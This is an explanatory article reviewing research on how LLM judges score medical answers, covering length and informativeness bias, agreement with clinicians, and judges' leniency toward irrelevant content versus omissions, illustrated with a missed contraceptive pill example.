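# Why AI judges may favour comprehensive medical answers over focused ones

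## How long medical answers are graded automatically

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that scores or compares answers from other models or from people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 7 studies from 2024 that used such a judge on a clinical task, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Researchers mostly use the scores to evaluate and rank systems. In 3 of the 49 studies reviewed in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the scores also guided the training of new models, so any quirk in the judge can pass into the systems it grades.

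LLM judges may score a comprehensive medical answer higher than a focused one, even when the focused answer settles the question. A comprehensive answer covers many related points, including some this asker may not need, while a focused answer keeps to what the asker needs in order to decide or act safely. Whether the preference is a mistake depends on the case, and how it arises depends on what the judge receives and what it has to return.

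### Why a model does the grading

A program can grade a multiple-choice exam without a judge by checking each letter against a key. This doesn't work reliably for free-text answers, because two good answers may share few words, and a dangerous answer may differ from a good one by a single "not".

Clinicians can read long medical answers, but not at the volume that model development produces. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes one project in which labelling 13,290 statements took 1,618 hours of clinician time, and another in which physicians took about ten minutes to assess a summary that an AI judge assessed in 22 seconds. Clinicians also disagree with one another, often about how much an answer should include.

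### The missed pill: an invented example

Suppose a person missed one combined contraceptive pill yesterday (the type that contains both an oestrogen and a progestin) and asks what to do. The pill is a standard brand and was an active pill, not a placebo; the person has missed no others recently and is not ill. The gold answer, meaning the reference answer that an expert wrote or approved, has three points: take the missed pill now, carry on with the pack, no extra contraception needed. A focused answer might read:

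> Take the missed pill now, even if you end up taking two today. Then carry on with the rest of the pack at your usual time. You don't need any extra contraception.

And a comprehensive one:

> If you missed one pill, take it as soon as you can, even if that means taking two in a day, and carry on with the pack. You don't need extra contraception. If you missed two or more in a row, take the most recent one, throw the other missed pills away and carry on with the pack, but use condoms or avoid sex until you have taken a pill every day for seven days in a row. If this happened in the last week of active pills, finish them and start the next pack without a break. Consider emergency contraception if you missed two or more pills in the first week and had unprotected sex in the past five days. If vomiting or diarrhoea lasts 48 hours or more, keep taking your pills and use condoms until you have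 been well, and taking them, for seven days. The pill does not protect against sexually transmitted infections, including HIV, so condoms may still be a good idea.

The medical content of both follows *Combined Hormonal Contraceptives*, the 2024 recommendations of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC gives all three gold points for one missed pill. Its advice is the same for a pill less than 24 hours late, so the exact hour of yesterday's missed pill does not matter. It allows for emergency contraception if the person also missed pills earlier in the cycle or in the last week of the previous one, so the example rules out those earlier missed pills.

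The additions are less secure than the core answer because British and American advice on illness differs. In *What to do if you're sick or have diarrhoea*, the NHS recommends extra contraception after more than 24 hours of diarrhoea, while the CDC's threshold is 48 hours. The NHS also tells people who vomit within three hours of taking a standard pill to take another, but the CDC considers a repeat dose unnecessary. A British clinician could therefore mark the comprehensive answer down for a sentence that this person didn't need.

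### What goes into the judge and what comes out

Four formats are in common use. They differ mainly in how much of the standard the judge has to supply for itself.

| Format | The judge receives | The judge returns | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | Question, one answer, a scale | A score, often with a reason | The judge itself, unless the prompt includes a gold answer |
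| Choice between two answers | Question, both answers, one or more criteria | A winner or a tie | Usually the judge itself |
| Checklist | Question, one answer, a list of criteria | Met or not met for each item; software adds up the points | The checklist, for whatever it lists |
| Comparison with a gold answer | Question, one answer, the gold answer | A match, a mismatch or a score | The gold answer, for what must be there |

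To get an overall rating of the focused answer, the researcher writes a prompt that names a scale, such as 1 to 5, and perhaps qualities such as accuracy, completeness and safety. The question and the answer follow, and the model generates a number. The prompt doesn't specify that covering three points is enough. If completeness is among the qualities, the judge has to infer what a complete answer would contain, and might plausibly use the contents of a typical leaflet on missed pills. Li, Li and colleagues define completeness as covering "the needed information without important omissions", which is sensible but doesn't specify who needs the information. They also warn that a generic request to rate "quality" is less likely to produce a clinically interpretable judgment than a rubric written for the kind of text being graded.

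In the second format, the judge receives both answers at once. Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024) used this format in *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, with real questions from the public. They gave the judge the medical question, Response A, Response B and six criteria, including correctness, helpfulness and harmfulness, but no gold answer. The judge had to return a verdict on each criterion (A, B, tie or neither) with a short explanation. The researchers told it not to let the order or length of the responses influence the verdict.

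The instruction about order did not fully work. When Hosseini and colleagues swapped the two responses, 17% of the verdicts changed, and they recorded these as ties or "neither". The least stable criterion was efficiency, which asks which answer is accurate "without omitting important relevant facts or including extraneous information". There, the swap changed 103 of 400 verdicts from GPT-4o and 181 of 400 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be steadier, but it is still notable that verdicts changed most where the judge had to weigh omission against excess with nothing to consult.

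A checklist, or rubric, breaks the standard into items. For the missed pill, one item might award five points if the answer says to take the pill as soon as possible, and another might award five if it says that no extra contraception is necessary. These are presence criteria, which give credit when the answer contains something. An answer satisfies an absence criterion by avoiding an error or unwanted content, such as telling this asker to use condoms for seven days. The judge decides item by item, and software computes the total. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, is the best-known example. The judge's own preferences have much less influence on a rubric score, but the score still depends on what the people who chose the items consider a good answer.

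The last format gives the judge the gold answer. Software can also compare an answer with the gold answer without a judge, for instance by counting shared words. Genovese and colleagues describe a GPT-4o judge that received a medical question, a clinician-approved answer and a system's answer, and scored the system's answer from 0 to 3 on six qualities, including relevance, succinctness and completeness. With the first prompt, its scores differed from the clinician's by 1.20 points on average. A version of the prompt with scored examples reduced the error to 0.94, and one with written scoring guidelines reduced it to 0.62. So even when the judge had a gold answer, changing its instructions roughly halved the error.

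In the missed pill example, a judge given the three gold points will find all of them in both the focused answer and the comprehensive one. The judge can use the gold answer to check whether anything is missing, but not to decide how to treat the comprehensive answer's four extra topics. Unless the prompt covers that, the judge falls back on its own standard.

### Length, coverage and generality

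The two invented answers differ in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse when discussing "verbosity bias", a judge's preference for longer answers beyond what their quality justifies.

Length is the number of words. The focused answer has 32 and the comprehensive one 178.

Coverage is the number of relevant points an answer includes, so it depends on which list of points is used. The focused and comprehensive answers both score three out of three against the gold answer, but the comprehensive answer scores far higher against a list of everything related to missed pills.

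Generality is the degree to which the advice would suit almost any asker. The sentence about sexually transmitted infections is more general than "Take the missed pill now" because it would fit under nearly any question about the pill.

These properties tend to occur together because the easiest way to cover more points is to write more, and the easiest points to add are the ones that apply to everybody. But they can occur separately. A writer could stretch the three gold points to 178 words with reassurance and repetition, without adding coverage, or compress the whole comprehensive answer into a terse 60-word list. A very short text can also be entirely general. The NHS's *What to do if you miss a combined pill*, for example, lists what the right action depends on (the type of pill, how many the person missed, the place in the pack) and refers readers to a pharmacist or the leaflet. This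 advice is safe for every reader but contains none of the three gold points.

Correcting for word count might deal with a judge that rewards length as such. It would do much less about a judge that rewards each additional topic, since that judge would still give the telegraphic list a higher score. Despite the "long-form" in the title of their benchmark, Hosseini and colleagues asked every model for three sentences at most. This cap limits differences in length, but one three-sentence answer can still touch on twice as many topics as another.

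### How well judges agree with clinicians

Four statistics recur in this literature.

- Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together; a judge that gives every answer exactly one point more than the doctors do still has a correlation of 1 with them.
- Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of cases in which two graders agree and c is the share one would expect from chance alone; 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.
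- AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen good answer above a randomly chosen bad one; 0.5 is guessing.
- An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome under two conditions: if a judge picks an answer 50% of the time (odds of 1) and a longer version of it 75% of the time (odds of 3), the odds ratio is 3, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the change made no difference.

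By these measures, the judges appear to agree fairly well with experts. Across the studies that reported a comparison with experts, Li, Li and colleagues found a median raw agreement of 0.83, a median kappa of 0.78 and a median correlation of 0.69. However, each median comes from only 10 to 13 of their 134 studies, and the figures vary considerably with how agreement is calculated. In one study, raw agreement was 0.80 but kappa was 0.59, because one rating was so common that two graders would often have agreed by chance. In another, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

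Experts themselves often disagree on some criteria. Hosseini and colleagues had two doctors vote on each pair of answers. On efficiency, the doctors agreed in 11% to 37% of cases, depending on the batch of questions, for a kappa between 0 and about 0.1. They seldom picked opposite winners; usually one doctor called a tie and the other picked a winner. They were also specialists in radiology and pathology, not the doctors who usually answer questions from the public. Even so, showing that an AI judge gets the balance between too little and too much wrong requires a human standard for comparison, and this evidence suggests that standard is unreliable.

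Li, Akhtar and colleagues draw on MedHELM, a large set of medical test tasks, where a panel of LLM judges agreed with clinicians slightly better (0.47) than clinicians agreed with each other (0.43). They treat disagreement among experts as a ceiling on how well any judge can do. That seems right but incomplete, because a judge can agree with clinicians as well as they agree with each other and still make different kinds of errors. Differences between two doctors may be random and largely cancel out over many answers. If a judge consistently favours broad answers, its errors don't cancel out, and they can change which model ranks first without changing the agreement figure.

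An audit of German hospital documents gives some support to this worry. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available models as judges of summaries, discharge letters and similar texts. Replacing the expert panel with these judges changed 57.2% of the category ratings and 41.7% of the winners in head-to-head comparisons. On summaries of clinical reports, the judges disagreed with the experts most consistently about succinctness, and overall they rated it too generously. They had no such problem with succinctness on nursing summaries. A judge that overrates succinctness lets surplus material pass, but these results are only a hint about how judges grade answers to patients' questions, because the audit covered hospital documents.

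Few researchers have directly checked whether the length of a medical answer affects the score an AI judge gives it. Of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 42 mainly scored answers one at a time and 7 used pairwise comparison. Thirteen tested their judge for bias of any kind, and only one tested for length bias.

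## How much judges favour longer answers, and how this is measured

There has been little testing on medical answers, so most of the evidence about length comes from general chat questions, maths problems, news summaries and questions about images. Some judges choose a padded answer most of the time, some hardly react to the padding, and at least one slightly favours the shorter answer. The results vary partly because the models differ and partly because bias is measured in different ways, so the same judge can look biased on one measure and neutral on another.

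### The first tests, in 2023

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They picked 23 answers containing a numbered list from responses to MT-Bench, their set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the researchers placed the new list in front of the old one, so every point appeared twice. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers (21 of 23), and GPT-4 failed on 8.7% (2 of 23). The judges were able to call a tie, and always did when the two answers were identical.

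Long answers don't usually repeat a list, though, and a judge can pass that test just by detecting the repetition. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) used ordinary answers instead. A small model wrote 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and GPT-4 compared them in pairs. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large.

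Saito and colleagues pointed out that this doesn't establish a bias, because the longer blog posts may have been better. So they then used a collection of conversations in which people had already chosen the more helpful of two responses. People also tended to prefer the longer response, but GPT-4's preference was stronger, and it often chose the longer response even when a person had preferred the shorter one.

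### Measuring length in ordinary pairs

The simplest way to measure length preference uses unedited model answers. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the second answer's length from the first's and records which one the judge chose. The researcher then calculates the correlation between length difference and the judge's choice across all pairs.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured judges' preference for length using four models' summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. Across four judges, the longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, with a correlation of about 0.25. The winners were only 13 to 14 words longer on average. The researchers then had the models rewrite their summaries until they were within 10% of a target length. After that, the longer summary won 57%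 of the time, with a correlation of about 0.16 and an average difference of one word.

The drop from 74% to 57% may be due to missing facts rather than length, because the rewriting also removed whatever facts the extra words had carried. The remaining 57% is hard to attribute to a single extra word, and probably reflects something correlated with length, such as which model wrote the summary.

A correlation between answer length and win rate includes any preference for longer answers that the judge shares with people, so a judge that simply agreed with people would show it too. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which reanalysed the published MT-Bench verdicts, reports a strong correlation of this kind for both the GPT-4 judge and the human annotators.

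The accuracy gap deals with this by bringing in a standard for which answer is right, usually a human choice. The researcher sorts the pairs into those where the longer answer is right and those where the shorter one is, works out the judge's accuracy in each group, and subtracts:

> accuracy gap = accuracy when the longer answer is right − accuracy when the shorter answer is right

The score would be 1 for a judge that always chose the longer answer and about 0 for one that chose at random. Saito and colleagues proposed the measure in an equivalent form, using error rates, and obtained 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

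The gap measures bias relative to the human raters, so if they overvalued length, a judge that overvalued it to the same degree would score zero. The measure also treats an answer that is one word longer the same as one that is three times as long, a weakness that Saito and colleagues acknowledge. Finally, the two groups of pairs may not be equally hard. If the longer answers that people preferred were much better than their rivals, while the shorter answers they preferred were only slightly better, a judge unaffected by length would make more mistakes in the second group, and the gap would wrongly suggest a bias.

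The gap can also be negative. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which give each answer a single score and are used mainly to train other models, on grade-school maths problems. One model, based on the older DeBERTa model, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise, a gap of +34 percentage points. A Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI picked it 56.2% of the time when it was verbose and 81.2% when it was concise, a gap of −25 points. Four of the five models in this comparison did better when the correct solution was concise.

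### Adding filler and cutting content

Researchers can also build the pairs themselves, so that they know what the longer answer adds. In an expansion pair, one answer repeats the information in the other using more words. In a truncation pair, one answer is complete and the other is the same answer with some content removed.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on both expansion and truncation pairs. For the 50 expansion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer, averaging 64 words, and a longer version that added no new facts, averaging 178. The questions covered maths, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and following instructions. The right verdict was always a tie, so the score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. For the 25 truncation pairs, Soumik cut answers of about 485 words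 to roughly 40% of their length, ending each at a complete sentence. The right verdict was the uncut answer.

With a short, plain prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 on the expansion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. For a judge that never called a tie, +0.44 would mean choosing the longer answer 72% of the time. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter answer at −0.12. On the truncation pairs, every judge preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

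Both tests are needed because a judge that always chose the longer answer would pass the truncation test, and one that always chose the shorter answer would pass the expansion test. Only a judge that responds to content should call a tie or prefer the shorter text in the expansion test, where the added text is filler, and choose the longer text in the truncation test, where the shorter answer is missing content. GPT-4o and Claude came closest to that pattern. The other three also appeared to recognise missing content, but they gave credit for filler too.

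The exact figures warrant some caution. In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so the base answer counted as the "longer" one. Claude's −0.12 amounts to a net difference of six pairs.

For the two judges that looked neutral, the prompt mattered at least as much as the model. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4o moved from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude from −0.12 to +0.06. Soumik also tested a combined prompt that added scores for five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning, with each comparison run in both orders. The combined prompt brought GPT-4o to +0.28 and Claude to +0.14. It also raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, and improved agreement for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash while increasing their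 preference for the longer answer. A researcher who chooses a prompt for its agreement with people could therefore get a judge that favours padding more.

The biases a padding test can detect also depend on which answer it pads. CALM, a widely used set of bias tests, padded only the worse answer. That could expose judges that like padding, but not judges that dislike it, because those make errors when the better answer is padded. Since padding may look either thorough or long-winded, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested for both biases. They used 500 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers of which one was clearer, and told the judges to ignore length. They padded the less clear answer in one version of the test and the clearer answer in the other.

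When the padding is on the better answer, a judge that switches to the other one may be right, because the better answer was better only for being clearer, and padding can make it less clear. To guard against this in a similar test, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had three people compare each of 250 padded answers with its original and rate whether the quality had changed.

### Near-zero bias in 21 judges

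The largest study seems to contradict all of this. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 human-labelled pairs of answers from MT-Bench, showing each pair in both orders. They measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The highest value was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. They concluded that sensitivity to verbosity had fallen substantially over two generations of models, but warned that they had used only one prompt and one definition.

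The choice of judges doesn't explain the disagreement, because all five of Soumik's judges were among the 21.

| Judge | Expansion pairs, short prompt (Soumik) | Expansion pairs, combined prompt (Soumik) | Length correlation on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 0.0009 |
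| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 0.0035 |

The two columns of scores and the column of correlations are on different scales, but the more important difference is in the pairs of answers being judged. On MT-Bench, the two answers come from different models and one is often plainly better, so a preference for length has little influence on the verdict. In an expansion pair, the answers differ in little except length, so even a mild preference for length can decide the verdict.

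Research on spoken answers shows that a bias towards longer answers can be real but have little effect on overall results. *AudioJudge* (2025) looked only at pairs that people had rated as ties and found that every judge preferred the longer answer. But ties made up only about 20% of the data, and the ranking of the systems stayed largely the same. The proportion was similar in Soumik's sample of 400 MT-Bench pairs, of which people had rated 24% as ties.

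This dilution probably doesn't explain correlations as low as 0.003, though. The audited judges agreed with the human verdicts on 79% to 85% of the pairs that people had not called ties, and *InspectorRAGet* found that people tend to prefer longer answers on MT-Bench. Even a judge with no bias of its own should therefore show some correlation with length. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone also typically shifts a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction, so the 21 values are closer to zero than expected, and the differences between judges are uninformative.

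One possible cause is an error in handling the two answer orders. If software records which position won but keeps the length difference from the original order, the results of the two orders cancel out. There is no evidence that this happened in the audit, but the mistake is easy to make. Soumik had to correct an earlier version of his own verbosity scores because they confused an answer's position with its length.

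If the audit's figures are right, word count explains almost none of the verdicts in a mixed set of pairs under one prompt. The figures don't show how a judge chooses between two equally correct answers, such as the two about the missed pill. The expansion pairs are closer to that situation, though there are few of them.

### Information instead of length

The extra sentences in the comprehensive pill answer contain information rather than filler, and a judge may respond to the two quite differently. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that split an answer's win rate into a part that depends on length and a part that does not. That analysis attributed the advantage of longer answers mainly to the amount of information they contain.

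Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, measured this preference directly in judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. They call an answer more informative if it goes further beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. In one case, the question was about the name of a park. One answer correctly stated that the image doesn't show the name, and the other gave a name and claimed it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although the same model, when asked the question itself, replied that the name could not be determined.

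To measure how common this was, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image and without considering correctness. On samples of 100 pairs from each of two benchmarks, its choices matched those of human annotators 91% and 94% of the time. The researchers then calculated two accuracy gaps. The first is the one described above, for length. The second replaces "longer" with "more informative":

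> informativeness bias = accuracy when the more informative answer is right − accuracy when the less informative answer is right

On the larger benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people in 85.3% of cases when they preferred the more informative answer and in 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one. The difference, 59.0 percentage points, is its informativeness bias. Its length bias was 32.9 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an informativeness bias of 40.6 points and a length bias of 9.9, so measuring length bias alone would have made the problem look fairly mild.

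The researchers also controlled for length by having GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition and wordier phrasing, without adding information, and keeping only pairs that ended up within five words of each other. Informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the preference remained when the answers were nearly equal in length, so adjusting for length would leave much of it in place.

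These numbers may not carry over directly to text. The judges made little use of the images. Without them, GPT-4o's overall accuracy on the larger benchmark fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%. A judge that hardly checks the facts has to rely on something else, and informativeness bias grew when the researchers removed the image. Image judges also seem to react strongly to wording, since *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that a wordier version of the same answer swayed them more than a change in order. Part of the preference may also come from the instructions, because the usual judging prompt lists "depth" and "level of detail" as criteria. But the human annotators used the same criteria and still chose the less informative answer when the other one was wrong.

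The distinction between length and information carries over to medical answers. A judge could score zero on expansion pairs and still prefer the comprehensive pill answer, because the advice on vomiting, emergency contraception and sexually transmitted infections is information in Zou and colleagues' sense. None of the researchers built their tests from medical questions, although a few may occur in the general conversations that Saito and colleagues used. In Zou and colleagues' critical cases, the more informative answer was wrong, which gave a careful judge a reason to reject it. The additions to the pill answer are correct by the CDC's standards, so a judge that checked every fact would find no error in them.

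## Why judges forgive irrelevant content more than omissions

A judge that finds no error in the comprehensive pill answer could still mark it down for including advice this person didn't need. The best evidence on whether judges do this comes from Rwanda, where *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with six local clinicians and found that most of the judges were too forgiving of irrelevant content but not of omissions.

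### Five judges and six clinicians in Rwanda

The questions and answers came from an earlier project by the same team, reported in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The team asked 101 community health workers, who provide frontline care with limited training, to describe typical patients and add the questions they would ask a clinician. Local doctors and nurses wrote answers, as did five language models.

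Six Rwandan general practitioners graded about 3,000 of these answers. For each answer, two of them gave scores from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and clear communication, and a third helped settle any difference of more than one point. The AI judges were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, the medical model MedGemma and the open-weight model GPT-OSS. All five received the same prompt, with the criteria, four examples of human scores and an instruction not to let length affect the result.

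Despite the instruction, three of the judges favoured long answers much more than the clinicians did. Williams and colleagues estimated how the odds of a higher score change when an answer is one standard deviation longer, a typical difference in length within the set. The third column of the table converts each odds ratio into an example.

| Who scored | Odds ratio for a longer answer | A 50% chance of reaching a given score becomes | Scores overall, compared with the clinicians' |
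|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 1.11 | 53% | Higher |
| Clinicians | 1.20 | 55% | – |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 55% | Much lower |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 66% | Higher |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.57 | 72% | Similar |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 | 77% | Much higher |

The clinicians also slightly favoured longer answers, so the relevant measure is how far a judge's preference for length differs from theirs. Claude's difference is notable because its scores were otherwise close to the clinicians', so its preference for length can't be explained by generous scoring overall.

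These differences are observational, since nobody lengthened or shortened an answer to test the effect. Clinicians wrote the shorter answers and language models wrote the longer ones, and the two sets probably also differ in structure and tone. All five judges date from 2025, and the team used one simple prompt without trying to improve it.

### Irrelevant content and omissions

One of the eleven criteria is whether the answer includes "unnecessary or unrelated information that could distract from the question at hand", and another is whether it leaves out critical information. Every judge except GPT-5 gave higher scores than the clinicians did for irrelevant content, and this was one of the two criteria on which the judges did worst. (The other was demographic bias, where they gave nearly every answer full marks.) The judges showed no such pattern on omissions.

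Length bias alone doesn't explain why judges forgive irrelevant content. MedGemma was less swayed by length than the clinicians were, but it was still too lenient on such content.

GPT-5 may not be a real exception. It scored more harshly than the clinicians on eight of the eleven criteria, so its stricter scores for irrelevant content may come from a general tendency to score low.

In the missed-pill example, this would give the comprehensive answer a small but systematic advantage. Suppose a clinician takes off one point for the advice about missing two or more pills, and the judge doesn't. The comprehensive answer then scores one point higher with the judge than with the clinician, while the focused answer, which doesn't include that advice, scores the same with both.

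Scores for the German hospital documents show a partly similar pattern. The judge that Pakull and colleagues examined most closely, a version of GPT-OSS, overrated the succinctness of clinical reports by 1.31 points on a five-point scale and underrated their thoroughness by 0.48 points. On the nursing summaries, it underrated thoroughness by 1.05 points but had no such problem with succinctness. So a judge can be strict about missing content without being lenient about extra content, and the two may have different causes.

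A model that is lenient in one setting can also be strict in another. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 as judges of diagnoses for patients in South African hospitals. The prompt included an expert panel's diagnosis and reasoning as the reference. All three models gave lower scores than the panel did, including Gemini, the most generous judge in the Rwandan study. The tasks in the two studies differ in too many ways to single out the reference as the reason.

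Williams and colleagues conclude that judges are better at identifying important omissions than at spotting irrelevant content. Their scores don't quite support this, because a judge can match the clinicians' average score for omissions while objecting to different answers, or to the same answers for different reasons.

### What judges think is missing

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*. They asked three models (Llama 3.3 70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM and GPT-5 Mini) to judge whether answers to patients' questions were complete, using a three-point scale, a five-point scale or a checklist written for the question.

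The answers came from MedExpert and from 1,281 conversations in HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark. MedExpert has 540 answers to questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, with clinicians' notes on what each answer left out and how much harm the omissions could do.

The judges could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones. Their AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing, and never exceeded 0.56 on MedExpert. Clinicians using these judges would still have had to read at least 90% of the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

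When an AI judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, it was often for different reasons. The judge identified all of the clinician's concerns in only 24.6% of these cases and some of them in 45.2%, and it raised entirely different concerns in the remaining 30.2%. This measure is lenient because it did not penalise judges for raising additional concerns.

On a question about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician objected that the answer didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge instead objected that it didn't say when to stop exercising and seek care, or which conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, rule out weightlifting. Unlike the clinician's objection, the judge's would apply to almost any question about exercise in pregnancy.

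Judges show the same tendency in their false alarms, when they call an answer incomplete that is complete by the clinician's standard. Depending on the type of scale or checklist, between 50% and 81% of these were complaints about non-essential gaps in an answer that had safely dealt with the question. The focused pill answer could draw the same complaint. On the five-point scale, an accurate answer that doesn't explain what to do if things get worse scores 3, which counts as incomplete. The top score goes to answers that anticipate further needs, as the comprehensive one does.

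But the judges weren't always strict about omissions. Misses outnumbered false alarms by 8,759 to 3,440, partly because more of the answers were incomplete to begin with. In 49% to 77% of the misses, the judge showed no sign of detecting the problem the clinician had identified.

On the three-point scale, two of the judges, Llama and OpenBioLLM, rated nearly every answer complete. Without worked examples, Llama identified 4% of the incomplete answers in HealthBench and none in MedExpert, while OpenBioLLM identified about 1% in each. GPT-5 Mini identified 39% in HealthBench and 52% in MedExpert. The low rates are partly due to the cut-off, which counted an answer as complete unless the judge reported an omission of great clinical significance, even if the judge reported a minor one.

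DeLucia and colleagues then added three worked examples and told the judges to search for missing information. With this prompt, Llama caught 47% of the incomplete HealthBench answers. Its AUC rose by much less, from 0.53 to 0.63, and GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58. The new prompt mostly made the judges more likely to call an answer incomplete. The share of false alarms in which the judge expected more clinical depth than a patient needs also rose, from 15.4% to 34.4%. How strict a judge seems about omissions therefore depends considerably on how strongly the prompt emphasises finding them.

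The HealthBench half of this evidence is weaker than the MedExpert half. Clinicians wrote the criteria for each HealthBench conversation but didn't label these answers as complete or incomplete. DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check each answer against the criteria, excluding those that penalise an answer, and called the answer complete if it met at least 75% of the rest. A focused answer that settled the question could therefore be labelled incomplete because it met too few criteria, and a judge that rightly accepted it would be marked wrong. The checklist judges applied the same criteria as GPT-4.1, which made their test circular, so the researchers excluded their high AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93 from the main result.

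The comparison of reasons also depends on a model. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, decided whether a judge and a clinician had raised the same concern, guided by a small number of hand-labelled examples.

### When researchers delete a fact

The strongest counter-evidence comes from clinical notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges that check a note against the consultation transcript. They started with notes whose facts they had verified and made flawed copies, removing a fact in 293 and adding or altering one in 202. They then measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the original, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5.

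Eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. When judging one note at a time, the best version flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones. By this measure, the judges were far worse at catching omissions than added or altered facts, which looks like the reverse of the Rwandan result.

The two results are compatible because the added content was different. In the notes, it was false or had no support in the transcript, so a judge could find the error by comparing two texts. Irrelevant content in a medical answer, however, can be entirely true. Fox and colleagues didn't test such additions, so we can infer little from their results about how judges treat them.

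The paper's results suggest that AI judges are not good at finding omissions. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, which the paper cites for comparison, doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The weakness may be specific to AI judges, though the two studies used different tasks.

In another of their experiments, asking about completeness made a judge more likely to find fault but no better at telling flawed texts from sound ones. Every flaw in the medical texts was a wrong statement, so there were no planted omissions to find. The judge was asked either whether a text was accurate or whether it was accurate and complete. It flagged 52.8% of the error-free texts with the first prompt and 72.9% with the second.

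### Possible causes

Researchers have proposed or hinted at several explanations for the asymmetry, and the evidence for them is uneven. One is that a judge can identify missing points from general knowledge, but has to consider the person's situation to identify irrelevant ones. For the question about the missed pill, the judge can easily list topics that often come up, such as vomiting, emergency contraception and infections, and count any that the answer leaves out as possible omissions. To call the paragraph on emergency contraception irrelevant, the judge has to work out that this person doesn't need it because they missed one pill and had missed no others recently.

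If that is right, judges should mostly complain about generic omissions and overlook specific ones, and decent evidence suggests they do. The false alarms in the completeness study fit the prediction about generic omissions, and the clinical notes fit the one about specific omissions, since the deleted facts concerned one particular patient and no general list would contain them.

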